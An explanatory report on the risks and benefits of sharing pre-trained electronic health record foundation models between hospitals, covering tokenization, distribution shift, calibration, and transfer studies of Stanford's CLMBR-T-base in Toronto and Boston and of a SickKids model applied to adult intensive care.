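# Risks of sharing pre-trained medical representations across hospitals and health systems

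## What hospitals share when they share a pre-trained model

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health provider's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and notes. A pre-trained representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from such a record, or from a single code, note or image. Other, much smaller models then use the embedding as input. The model that computes it is often an EHR foundation model, a large model that developers pre-train on many patients' records without task labels so that other people can adapt it to many tasks.

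Hospitals share a pre-trained model by passing on its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who holds the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. The source site is the institution whose records trained the model, and the target site is the institution that reuses it. A target site with modest data can use patterns learned from millions of patients it never treated. Its predictions then also depend on the source site's patient population and recording habits, and the source site has released weights derived from its patients' records.

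### From a patient's record to a predicted risk

An invented patient, a 67-year-old woman, arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Staff register the visit, note the symptom, order a CT scan of the arteries in her chest and measure her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 1.9 mg/dL. The hospital's software stores each of these as a code. In slides from a Stanford lecture that map a similar visit, the visit and the scan have codes from CPT, the American billing list for medical services, and the shortness of breath has one from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Other events have codes from LOINC, which covers tests and documents, and from SNOMED, a general clinical vocabulary. *EHRAdapt* (2026), a method for adapting language models to health records, represents a history like hers as a sequence of triples (c, m, t), where c is a code, m is the kind of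 event and t is a time.

The next step turns events into tokens, the entries in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is fixed, so each measured value has to fit into one of a limited number of bins. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided each test's results into ten bins of equal size, using data from the hospital where they pre-trained. If the top bin for creatinine starts at 1.6 mg/dL, the woman's result becomes the token "creatinine, top tenth". Stanford Shah Lab's released model *gpt-base-2048-clmbr* also uses bins, and in its sample code a measurement of 26.3 becomes a token that covers the range from 26.0 to 28.9.

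These bins are based on the source site's patients. A creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL may be quite ordinary in a kidney hospital, but it still gets the "top tenth" token. A laboratory outside the United States would probably report the same result as 168 µmol/L. Unless somebody converts the units, every patient's creatinine there will fall in the top bin, or match no token if the unit is part of the token.

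Guo, Lee and colleagues describe several other choices developers make at this stage. A code and its value can share one token or take two. Developers can represent time as the patient's age in days at each event, or as extra tokens for the gaps between events. They can treat a blood test as one event, or as an order, a specimen collection and a result, each with its own timestamp. They make these choices before pre-training, and every later user inherits them. The software usually drops any local code that is not in the vocabulary.

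Then comes pre-training. Given the codes so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

−log P(cᵢ₊₁ | c₁, …, cᵢ)

If the model gave a 25% probability to the CT scan that came next, the loss for that step would be 1.39. At 50%, it would be 0.69. Training repeats this calculation over many events (2 billion tokens from 2.57 million patients in the Shah Lab's case). No clinician has to label anything, because the next entry in the record is the answer.

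A model that predicts well must have captured that shortness of breath often precedes a chest scan, and perhaps that doctors hesitate to use contrast dye when a patient's creatinine is raised. The second pattern reflects how doctors practice. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, stress that a training algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of practice from patterns of disease, and uses any that improve its predictions.

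Models can also be pre-trained on tasks other than next-event prediction. In *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models*, Mataraso, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) hid 15% of the tokens in each history and trained a model to fill them in. They also tried pre-training on a single outcome, major cardiac events. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting the next token neglects much of what a record holds, including when an event happens and how a measured value changes the odds of later events, so they train on timing and values together.

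To make a prediction, the target site runs the woman's history through the model up to a chosen moment, such as midnight on the day of admission. The model's internal state after her last event is her embedding. In the model of Guo, Lee and colleagues, the embedding is a list of 768 numbers, none of which has a clinical meaning that anyone could look up. The Shah Lab's sample code instead represents the patient by the model's output scores, one for each of 39,818 tokens. Two hospitals that both say they use "the embedding" may therefore be using different representations.

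What remains is the task head, a small predictor for one outcome. For death in hospital it is typically a logistic regression,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·R + b)),

where R is the embedding and the target site estimates w and b from its own past patients. If w·R + b comes to −1.4 for this woman, her predicted risk is about 20%.

### How much of the model the target site changes

When a hospital keeps the shared weights fixed and trains only the head locally, it uses the model as a frozen encoder. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, write the encoder's output as R = f_θ(X), where X is the patient's sequence of events and θ is the fixed weights. Training only the head takes little compute because a head on a 768-number embedding has 769 parameters to estimate, while the encoder has more than a hundred million. One encoder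 can also serve dozens of heads.

In full fine-tuning, the target site trains the head and the shared weights together on labelled outcomes. The model can then adapt further to local patients, but with a few hundred cases it can also fit chance patterns in the sample. Each task also ends up with its own copy of the model. Intermediate methods train fewer weights. Mataraso and colleagues froze some layers and updated the rest, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

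Continued pre-training needs no labels. The target site resumes next-event prediction on its own records, then freezes the model and trains heads on it as before. Guo, Fries and colleagues mention the known hazard of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned from the old data. Continued pre-training also leaves the vocabulary and bins unchanged unless someone extends them. The new weights derive from two hospitals' patient records, which matters if the target site wants to pass the model on.

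### What a release contains

Pre-trained models of medical records existed before developers commonly shared them. In the 2010s, researchers used a technique from language processing to give each medical code a fixed vector, learned from the codes that tended to appear near it. A patient's representation was then little more than an average of these vectors. Models that processed a patient's whole history in order appeared around 2020. According to *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), *CLMBR* (2021) showed that next-event prediction could produce patient representations that transfer between tasks. In 2024, Foresight and ETHOS used the same kind of objective to generate possible futures for a patient. CoMET (2025) extended the approach to larger models and datasets, according to *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026). Few of the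 early developers shared their weights. Wornow, Xu and colleagues reviewed 34 record models in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (2023) and attributed this to privacy concerns and mismatched record formats. Later that year, Wornow, Thapa and colleagues published the weights of the Stanford model CLMBR-T-base in *EHRSHOT* (2023).

A usable release has several parts:

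- The weights. The Shah Lab's file holds 117 million of them.
- The vocabulary and the value bins, normally packed into a program called a tokenizer. Without it the weights are useless, since nobody would know which token number 2,049 is.
- Code mappings, which translate a hospital's local codes into those the model expects. For the Shah Lab's model these are the standard codes of the OMOP Common Data Model, a shared database format to which many hospitals map their records.
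- Documentation and a licence: whose records, from what years, with what processing, for what permitted use.

The mappings are easy to underrate. PyPI's *CEHR-BERT*, an open-source record model, accepts data in OMOP or in MEDS, a simpler event-by-event format, but its developers warn that a model trained on one will not work with the other because the two use different identifiers for the same condition. OHDSI's *Meds Slidedeck* (2026) advertises a ready-made converter from OMOP to MEDS. But MEDS does not restrict what goes into the code column, so two hospitals can both have valid MEDS files with hardly a code in common.

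The records normally stay at the source site. Stanford, unusually, released de-identified histories of 6,739 patients for testing, but the 2.57 million used for training remain private. The source site's coding rules mostly stay behind as well, and often nobody has written them down. They cover, for example, whether suspected diagnoses go on the record or only confirmed ones, whether billing codes appear during the stay or after it, and which blood tests the admission form orders by default. The Shah Lab warns in its documentation that the model will reflect how Stanford delivers care and may not generalise to other hospitals, and it restricts the model to research. The warning is fair, but a target site cannot work out from it which of Stanford's habits differ from its own.

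### The case for sharing

Most hospitals could not build such a model themselves. Wornow, Thapa and colleagues argue that they lack the computing resources. They also have too few patients, and Guo, Fries and colleagues note that most researchers struggle to obtain a dataset of more than a million people. Labels are even scarcer. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and a complication that occurs in one admission in 200 collects 50 cases a year, and a clinician may have to read the chart to confirm each one. If the embedding already captures most of what is useful in the history, 50 cases may be enough to train a useful predictor. Guo, Fries and colleagues also argue that if regulators come to require certified models, hospitals may need access to certified weights to use a model at all.

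The remaining argument concerns privacy. Hospitals can share weights without sharing patient records, and people tend to presume that weights are less sensitive. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) makes a related claim about federated learning, in which hospitals train a model jointly without pooling their data. It argues that this allows integration across institutions without compromising privacy. Stanford is more cautious. To download the Shah Lab's weights, researchers must accept a "Credentialed Health Data License" and prove they have completed a research-ethics course, much as they would for a patient dataset. This caution is reasonable because ordinary next-event training does nothing to prevent a model from memorising facts about particular patients.

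### How two hospitals can differ

A shared model is useful at the target site only if what it learned at the source site also holds there. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is the record as the model receives it and y is the outcome, the source site's data follow a joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). The target site's data may depart from this distribution in several ways.

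The mix of patients, P(x), may differ between hospitals while the relationship between record and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* gives an example in which patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, where the developers had trained their model. In principle, a good predictor still works under covariate shift, but Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this is not guaranteed for kinds of patient missing from the training data.

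P(y), the share of patients who have the outcome, may also change. In the same breast study, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory. Suppose P(x | y) is the same at both sites, meaning that sick patients at one look like sick patients at the other, and likewise for healthy patients. The new site can then correct a prediction by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the outcome's odds at the new site to those at the original site. For example, if 10% of comparable patients die at the hospital where the 67-year-old's predicted risk was 20%, and 5% die at another hospital that borrows the whole predictor, her corrected risk at the second hospital is about 11%.

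A change in P(y | x) is harder, because the same record now means a different risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives differing standards of care as one cause. Lasko and colleagues use a well-known pneumonia model to illustrate asking a model the wrong question, but the case also shows how differences in care can change risk. In the data behind that model, patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. In a hospital that treats asthmatic patients like everyone else, "pneumonia with asthma" should predict a worse outcome.

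A patient record is the result of a process that turns the patient's true state, z, into codes, x. This process can vary between hospitals, so P(x | z) can differ even when their patients are identical. Castro and colleagues introduced this notation for scanners and imaging protocols and suggested that it could extend to patient records. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals may use different LOINC codes for equivalent tests, and that hospitals differ in which observations they make and when. For example, lactate is a blood test that helps to detect sepsis. If a hospital runs it on every emergency patient, the presence of a lactate token adds no information about those patients. If doctors order it only when they suspect a problem, the token is a sign that a doctor was worried, whatever the result.

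*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines a clinical presence shift as a change in P(O, E), where O is which measurements a hospital takes and E is the time since the last encounter. The patients stay the same, and so do the outcomes that follow from a given state and pattern of observation. The shift changes both the distribution of observed records and the apparent link between record and outcome. A target site that looks only at its own data will see these as two separate problems, although they have the same cause.

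The kinds of shift also differ in what a hospital needs to detect them. It can detect a shift in P(x) from unlabelled records and a shift in P(y) from outcome counts. Detecting a shift in P(y | x) requires many records linked to outcomes. Detecting a shift in P(x | z) requires someone who knows what was really wrong with the patients, because the database does not record z.

### Measuring whether a prediction is any good

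The most common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUPRC summarizes precision (the share of flagged patients who truly have the outcome) across all levels of recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags). Its baseline, the score from random guessing, is the outcome's prevalence (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*, 2024). An AUPRC of 0.20 is therefore twice the baseline in a hospital where 10% of patients die and four times the baseline where 5% do, so comparing AUPRCs across hospitals without knowing the prevalences is close to meaningless.

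Neither measure shows whether the predicted risks are accurate. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged because the ranking stays the same. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error. Guo, Fries and colleagues compute it by sorting patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk, then averaging the gaps between each group's mean prediction and its observed rate. A small error can be misleading when the outcome is rare. If the true rate is 1%, a model that gives everyone a 2% risk has an error of only 0.01, even though the predicted risk is twice the true rate.

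All of these numbers also depend on outcomes recorded by the target site. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive-care data in which an outcome is visible only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. A patient who wasn't tested for low sodium has no label, so a hospital that tests sparingly scores the model on the patients its doctors were already worried about.

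## A Stanford model reused in Toronto and Boston

In 2024, Guo and colleagues published the first careful test of a publicly released EHR model at other hospitals. They tested CLMBR-T-base, whose weights Stanford had released the year before, on the records of children in Toronto and adults in Boston. The model has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients treated at Stanford's adult and children's hospitals between 2008 and 2022.

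### Two hospitals and eight predictions

The Toronto data came from The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and covered 1.8 million patients between 2018 and 2023. The Boston data came from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified dataset available to approved researchers. It covers about 340,000 emergency and intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. The model accepts only standard OMOP codes, so Guo and colleagues first had to map both datasets to those codes. For Boston, they could use mapping code that the OMOP community had already written.

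They then picked one hospital admission per patient, which gave them 37,960 children in Toronto (median age 7) and 44,055 adults in Boston (median age 56).

The researchers predicted eight outcomes. Three were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other five were severely abnormal blood results: glucose below 3 mmol/L, sodium below 125 mmol/L, potassium above 7 mmol/L, haemoglobin below 70 g/L (anaemia) and platelets below 50 × 10⁹/L. They made each prediction at midnight on the day of admission or, for readmission, on the day of discharge, using everything in the record up to then. They left out patients who had already had the outcome.

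Guo and colleagues compared the frozen Stanford encoder, with locally trained heads, against two alternatives at each hospital. The first was gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. It used counts of how often each code had appeared in the last day, in the week before that, and earlier, which came to about 30,000 columns in Toronto and 80,000 in Boston. The second was a local foundation model with the same architecture as Stanford's, pre-trained from scratch on up to 1.6 million patients in Toronto or 290,000 in Boston. The table gives their results, averaged over the eight tasks.

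| Model | AUROC, Toronto | AUROC, Boston | Calibration error, Toronto | Calibration error, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient boosting | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Stanford model after continued pre-training | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Local foundation model | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The frozen model scored higher than boosting at both hospitals, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Toronto, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.009 to 0.072. After continued pre-training on each hospital's own records, the advantage roughly doubled and became significant at both sites.

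The last row shows that the local foundation model significantly outperformed the frozen Stanford model in both cities, and that continued pre-training only brought the Stanford model up to the local model's level. A hospital with a million patients' records and the resources to pre-train on them therefore gained no accuracy by borrowing the Stanford model, though it could save effort.

The difference in calibration is large given how rare deaths were. Only 0.6% of the Toronto children died in hospital, and boosting's average calibration error for that outcome was 1.3 percentage points, more than twice the death rate. The frozen model's error was 0.2 points. Recalibrating the boosted model would have been easy and might have removed much of the difference, but Guo and colleagues don't describe trying it.

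### Common outcomes and rare ones

Boosting models trained on local data predicted long stays better than any version of the Stanford model. In Toronto, the local model scored 0.866, compared with 0.815 for the frozen Stanford model and 0.839 for the Stanford model after continued pre-training. In Boston, the scores were 0.831, 0.792 and 0.823, respectively.

Long stays were also by far the most common outcome, with 6,115 cases in Toronto and 12,215 in Boston, and the other tasks suggest that the number of cases mattered. Eight tasks at two hospitals give sixteen comparisons between boosting and the frozen model. Boosting did better in all four comparisons where the hospital had more than 2,000 cases. The frozen model did better in eleven of the other twelve, and was behind by 0.001 on anaemia in Toronto.

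This is roughly what one would expect. With thousands of labelled cases, boosting can learn which of its 30,000 or 80,000 columns are useful, including columns for local codes that the Stanford model cannot use. With a few hundred cases it can't, so a ready-made summary of the patient helps. Length of stay may also be a special case, since it depends on how a hospital organises discharges and whether the patient has somewhere to go, and little of that would carry over from California.

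The results for rare outcomes are shaky, however. Only 92 children in the Toronto cohort developed very low sodium, so the test set, 15% of patients, would have held about 14 of them. Boosting scored 0.783 on this task, with a 95% interval from 0.579 to 0.957, and the frozen model scored 0.925. On a simple average of the task scores, this single task accounts for about two-thirds of the frozen model's advantage in Toronto. Without it the advantage shrinks from 0.027 to 0.011. The advantage after continued pre-training holds up better, at 0.030 without the sodium task. (How many outcomes a hospital needs for a local test is a question for later.)

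The Boston readmission result has the same weakness. The frozen model scored 0.695 and boosting scored 0.619, but the cohort had just 259 readmissions and the two intervals overlap widely.

### How much labelling and data the model saved

The strongest argument for sharing was that most hospitals have few labelled cases. To test it, Guo and colleagues trained heads on 2 to 1,024 examples and repeated each experiment 20 times. Half the examples had the outcome when there were enough such cases.

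With 128 examples, a head on the continued-pre-trained model averaged 0.850 in Toronto and 0.798 in Boston, according to the supplement to Guo and colleagues. Boosting averaged 0.752 and 0.710 with the same number of examples, and needed the entire training set to reach 0.855 and 0.807. Guo and colleagues describe the small-sample result as matching fully trained boosting, which is fair because the intervals are wide. The frozen model scored lower, at 0.820 and 0.758 with 128 examples, and in Boston it no longer outperformed boosting at 512.

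Finding a sample of 128 patients can require searching thousands of admissions, because half the patients must have had the outcome. At Toronto's death rate, a hospital would have to go through about 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths. In Boston it would take about 1,800. The researchers also kept the validation sets, on which they tuned the heads, at full size, which required several thousand more labelled patients for each task. They assumed that hospitals would have larger sets available for evaluation anyway. This is reasonable for deaths and blood results, because the database already records them. It is less reasonable for diagnoses that a clinician has to confirm by reading the chart, which are the labels a hospital would most want to need fewer of.

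Guo and colleagues also varied the share of each hospital's training patients used for continued pre-training, from 0.1% to 80%. With 10% in Toronto, or 40% in Boston, they could no longer detect a difference in performance between the adapted Stanford model and a local model pre-trained on all the hospital's training patients. They therefore claim that a hospital can use 60 to 90% less patient data. Continued pre-training was also faster than pre-training from scratch, by 70% in Toronto and 58% in Boston.

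The claim about data deserves some caution. With 10% of Toronto's patients, the adapted model scored 0.887, while the full local model scored 0.900. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is well over half of the gap that continued pre-training was supposed to close. More importantly, models trained from scratch also did well on partial data. With 20% of Toronto's patients, both approaches scored 0.891. With 40% of Boston's, the adapted model scored 0.844 and the model from scratch 0.845. So at these sample sizes, starting from Stanford's weights would have reduced a hospital's computing time but hardly reduced the number of patients it needed.

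The weights were most useful to a hospital with little data of its own. A model pre-trained from scratch on 1% of Toronto's training patients, somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 children, scored 0.837, far below the frozen Stanford model's 0.880. At 5%, the local model reached 0.866 and the difference was no longer significant. Continuing to pre-train the Stanford model on the 1% sample lowered its score slightly, to 0.876. A small hospital would have done best to use the model frozen and put its effort into the heads.

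### Why the Stanford model travelled better than the others

Guo and colleagues suspected that the Stanford model transferred well because it was trained on a large and varied group of patients. To check, they ran the Toronto model on Boston patients and the Boston model on Toronto patients. Each did significantly worse than the Stanford model in the same city, with or without continued pre-training.

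The Toronto model did particularly badly on anaemia in Boston, scoring 0.805 against 0.854 for the Stanford model and 0.878 for local boosting. Averaged over all eight tasks, the frozen Toronto model scored about 0.78 in Boston and boosting scored 0.807, so a Boston hospital would have done better with no shared model than with Toronto's. The Boston model compared better with boosting in Toronto, where its average of about 0.85 was close to boosting's.

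These results fit the idea that a bigger and more varied source makes a better shared model, but they cannot separate the effect of size from that of variety. Stanford had the most patients and was the only source with both a general adult population and a children's hospital. Its model had therefore learned from children before anyone applied it to the children in Toronto. The Toronto model had not learned from any adult hospital, and the Boston model had learned only from emergency and intensive-care patients. Separating the two effects would require pre-training on a smaller sample of Stanford patients or on Stanford adults alone, and Guo and colleagues did not do either.

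The number of patients is also a poor measure of a dataset's size. Toronto's pre-training data had more than five times as many patients as Boston's but only a little over half as many coded events, 100 million against 180 million. That averages about 60 events per child in Toronto and 600 per patient in Boston. For a model that learns by predicting the next event, each Boston record therefore provides far more training examples.

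The Stanford model achieved these results with incomplete records. Its vocabulary lacks many codes that the other two hospitals use, so it processed 50.9% fewer coded events than the local model in Toronto and 30.9% fewer in Boston. Continued pre-training did not restore the missing events, but it still closed the performance gap with the local models.

Much of a patient's record must be redundant for predicting these eight outcomes. A child with failing kidneys will have abnormal tests, certain drugs and probably a specialist's visit in her record, and a model that misses one of these can still use the others. But average scores cannot rule out that the losses hurt some patients badly. A child whose rare disease is recorded only under a local code would appear healthier in the model's input than she is, and a few such children would barely change an AUROC calculated over thousands.

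### Carrying over the task head as well

In all of these comparisons the target hospital trained its own heads. A hospital with very few labelled cases might want to borrow the head too, but that can go wrong, for example when death rates differ between the two hospitals. In this study, 1,599 of the 44,055 Boston patients (3.6%) died in hospital, compared with 216 of the 37,960 Toronto patients (0.6%).

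Suppose that a head trained in Boston gives a child in Toronto a 20% risk of death. If the two hospitals differ only in prevalence, the child's risk needs the odds correction from the previous section:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [q′ / (1 − q′)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the borrowed prediction, p′ is the corrected one, q is the death rate at the source site and q′ is the death rate at the target site. A 20% risk is odds of 0.25. The odds of death are 0.036/0.964 = 0.0373 in Boston and 0.006/0.994 = 0.0060 in Toronto, so the ratio is about 0.16. The corrected odds are 0.040, which is a risk of about 3.9%. (With the exact counts in place of the rounded rates, it is 3.7%.)

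Without the correction, the borrowed head overstates this child's risk about fivefold. An alarm set at 10% would go off for children whose real risk was 1.8%. This error would not show up in the AUROC.

Guo and colleagues avoided this by training every head on the target hospital's own patients, so the head's intercept could settle at the local death rate. They did need a version of the formula for their small-sample experiments, because in a balanced sample half the patients have the outcome. With q = 0.5 the last bracket equals 1, and the formula becomes the one in their paper:

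p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q′)/q′)

For example, if a head trained on 64 deaths and 64 survivors predicts a 50% risk of death for a Toronto child, the corrected risk is 0.6%, the hospital's average.

The 3.9% is a best case because it assumes that children who die in Toronto have the same kind of records as adults who die in Boston, and likewise for survivors. This is hard to believe when the median age is 7 in Toronto and 56 in Boston, and adjusting for prevalence cannot correct for any difference in the records.

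In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model on MIMIC-IV and trained heads on its Boston patients to predict death, long stay, intensive-care admission and mechanical ventilation. They then applied both the model and the heads to patients at the University of Chicago Medical Center and found that performance "can seriously degrade".

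Prevalence cannot explain much of this, because the death rates were close: 2.2% of hospitalisations in the Boston test set and 2.7% in Chicago. Correcting for the difference would raise a predicted risk of 20% to only 24%. The records differed far more. The first 24 hours of a stay produced an average of 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago, although about 14% of patients at both were in intensive care during that time. An outlier detector that Burkhart and colleagues trained on the Boston embeddings flagged 9% of hospitalisations in the Boston test set and 48% in Chicago.

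The Boston outliers may help explain what happened. They averaged 467 tokens each, and 87% of them were in intensive care within a day. So in the Boston data a long record usually meant a very sick patient, while in Chicago a record of nearly that length was normal. A head that had learned the Boston pattern would misjudge many ordinary Chicago patients. Burkhart and colleagues did not isolate this mechanism, and the Chicago data are also unusual because they run from March 2020 to March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both hospitals' data were already in the same intensive-care format, so a common format was evidently not enough. Further fine-tuning on only 5% of the Chicago patients helped.

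### Later tests and what remains untested

Three of the people who ran the multi-centre study had also helped to build CLMBR-T-base. A separate team has since used the model to predict death, hospital admission and the onset of 23 diseases within a year for 387,464 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*). Other researchers have tried the model on Italian records, which a later section covers.

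The vocabulary problem was much worse there. Hegselmann and colleagues could map only 7,969 of the cohort's 50,702 codes (16%) to the model's vocabulary. The mapped codes covered a quarter of the recorded events. The frozen model still averaged 0.736, compared with 0.708 for boosting on code counts. Boosting did better on hospital admission, 0.709 to 0.689, but much worse on new diagnoses, many of which were rare. The pattern was much the same in Toronto and Boston.

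The best model in this test was a general-purpose text-embedding model whose training data, by design, included no medical records. Hegselmann and colleagues gave it each patient's history as a plain list of code descriptions, and it averaged 0.751. When they restricted it to the codes that CLMBR-T-base can read, its score fell to 0.743, so about half of its lead came from having more of the record. It was also much slower, taking almost 22 hours to produce the embeddings on a benchmark of Stanford patients, compared with six minutes for CLMBR-T-base.

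Some of the Stanford model's lead in Toronto and Boston may come from the limited inputs given to the boosted models in the multi-centre study, which had only counts of codes. On the same benchmark as above, Hegselmann and colleagues gave boosting measured values and broader disease categories as well as counts. Boosting then averaged 0.777 on Stanford's own patients, while CLMBR-T-base averaged 0.769. The difference is within the margin of error, but CLMBR-T-base should have had an advantage at its home hospital.

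Guo and colleagues did not examine fairness, meaning whether the model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others. SickKids does not routinely collect data on race, so they could not compare error rates by race there, but they could have compared them by age or sex. The UK Biobank test is not very useful for comparing races either, because 94% of its participants were white.

They recommend de-identified training data, patient consent and access only for accredited people, but they did not test privacy or try to recover patient information from the weights. Other teams have since run such audits on models of coded records, and a later section covers their results.

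The study was retrospective, and no doctor in either city saw the predictions while treating patients. A better AUROC for very low sodium would help a child only if the warning came early enough, somebody acted on it, and the staff had not already ordered the test. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that some hospitals lack the resources for continued pre-training, the step that produced the significant gains. The study used fairly modest hardware, up to four Nvidia V100 graphics processors, but a hospital would also need staff who could map its records to OMOP and run the training.

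## A children's hospital model applied to adult intensive care

In the 2024 study, the model pre-trained on children's records from SickKids in Toronto performed worst outside its own hospital. In March 2026, Guo, Lee and colleagues at SickKids returned to the Toronto-to-Boston pairing to examine how much the results depend on tokenization, the step that turns a record into tokens.

The researchers pre-trained eight models with the same architecture on the records of about 2 million SickKids patients. The models covered every combination of three two-way choices: whether a code and its value share a token, whether time is represented by the patient's age in days or by tokens for the gaps between events, and whether the data for a blood test include its order and specimen collection or only its result.

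The researchers then froze the encoders and trained heads on SickKids admissions for 74 outcomes and on 58,513 Boston admissions from MIMIC-IV for 13 of those outcomes. The median age was 7 in Toronto and 54 in Boston. The researchers describe the Boston patients as an intensive-care cohort, but many were probably ordinary inpatients, because MIMIC-IV also includes people who came through the emergency department and only 3% of these admissions ended in death.

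The best Toronto model had an average AUROC of 0.815 in Boston, compared with 0.842 for the best model the team pre-trained from scratch on Boston's records.

### How a code disappears without an error message

Before pre-training, the software assigns a number to every distinct token in the source site's records. The simplest Toronto vocabulary with shared tokens had 25,263 tokens, and the model has a row of weights for each. A hypothetical 75-year-old in Boston with Alzheimer's disease has a diagnosis that is unlikely to occur in a children's hospital.

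1. The hospital maps the diagnosis to its standard OMOP code. This works, because OMOP covers adult diseases too.
2. The tokenizer looks for the code in the Toronto vocabulary and finds no entry, so there is no row of weights to fetch.
3. The tokenizer skips the event and moves on to the next one.
4. The encoder computes its 768 numbers from the shortened history, and the task head turns them into a risk.

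This causes no error, because a short history is a valid input. The model's input for this patient is the same as for someone without Alzheimer's. A test that appears in Toronto's records can also be lost if its result is written in words Toronto never used, such as "detected" instead of "positive".

In Boston, the overall out-of-vocabulary rate was 69.8%. The rate exceeded 85% for events that consist of a code alone and for events with a text result, so it must have been lower for events with a numeric result.

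Guo, Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about what the 69.8% represents. Their methods section describes a share of events, but their discussion mentions a share of "clinical codes". The two can be very different, because a hospital could lose 70% of its distinct codes and hardly any of its events if the missing codes were all rare.

A follow-up from the same hospital nearly settles the question. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the share of Boston events that the software removes, and reports 69% for a similar Toronto model, or roughly 125 million of 181 million events. The overlap in distinct names was far smaller, with only 1,153 of Boston's 36,524 event descriptions (3%) also occurring in the Toronto data.

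### Familiar tokens with a different meaning

The out-of-vocabulary rate does not count events whose token exists but means something else at the target site. For example, Guo, Lee and colleagues kept the value bins from SickKids, so they sorted the Boston adults' results by deciles of the children's results.

Normal ranges for many tests change with age. *A pipeline for the fully automated estimation of continuous reference intervals* draws on a Canadian project, CALIPER, that set separate ranges by age for creatinine, haemoglobin and alkaline phosphatase. Growing bones release the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, so healthy children have much more of it in their blood than healthy adults.

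Suppose the normal range is 150 to 380 units per litre for a 7-year-old and 40 to 120 for a 54-year-old. Suppose also that Toronto's lowest tenth is everything below 100, and its fifth tenth runs from 190 to 215. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Result | Token | In a 7-year-old | In a 54-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | lowest tenth | far too low | normal |
| 95 | lowest tenth | too low | normal |
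| 200 | fifth tenth | normal | well above normal |

An adult with a result of 200 may have liver or bone disease, but gets the same token as a typical healthy child. Training the head locally can partly correct this. The head can raise the predicted risk for Boston patients with that token if they tend to do badly and the embedding still reflects the token clearly enough.

The loss of detail is permanent because adults with results of 60 and 95 have the same token, and no amount of training on Boston outcomes can separate them by this test. Most healthy adults would fall into the lowest tenth here, so only one or two of the scale's ten steps would apply to them.

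A target site could recompute the bin boundaries from its own patients' data and keep the old tokens, so that "top tenth" would again mean high for that hospital. Guo, Lee and colleagues did not test this. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* covers three datasets, but it does not show whether this would work either, because it fitted a new vocabulary and new bins to each one.

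Deciles can lose important detail even at the hospital where they were computed. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe a model from Epic, an American maker of health-record software. They point out that deciles can put mildly and critically raised results in the same bin, and they used 30 bins instead, which distinguish extreme values better. They also trained the model on adults and 49 million children together, with age tokens as fine as one per day for the first week of life. A model trained this way can learn that a bin's meaning depends on age. The Toronto models had few if any adults to learn this from.

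It is less clear that better bins improve predictions. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, trained 156 models on MIMIC-IV and found no consistent gain from finer bins or from bins anchored to normal ranges. But they trained and tested the models at one hospital, where even plain deciles fit the patients, so they didn't measure what happens when a hospital uses bins from elsewhere.

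### Which design choices still helped in Boston

All three tokenization choices made a small but clear difference at SickKids, while only one made a clear difference in Boston. The table gives the average AUROC gains that Guo, Lee and colleagues estimated, with 95% intervals.

| Choice | SickKids, 74 outcomes | Boston, 13 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Code and value in one token | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.009) | 0.008 (0.005 to 0.011) |
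| Age in days instead of gap tokens | 0.007 (0.005 to 0.008) | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| Order and collection steps included | 0.007 (0.006 to 0.008) | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.004) |

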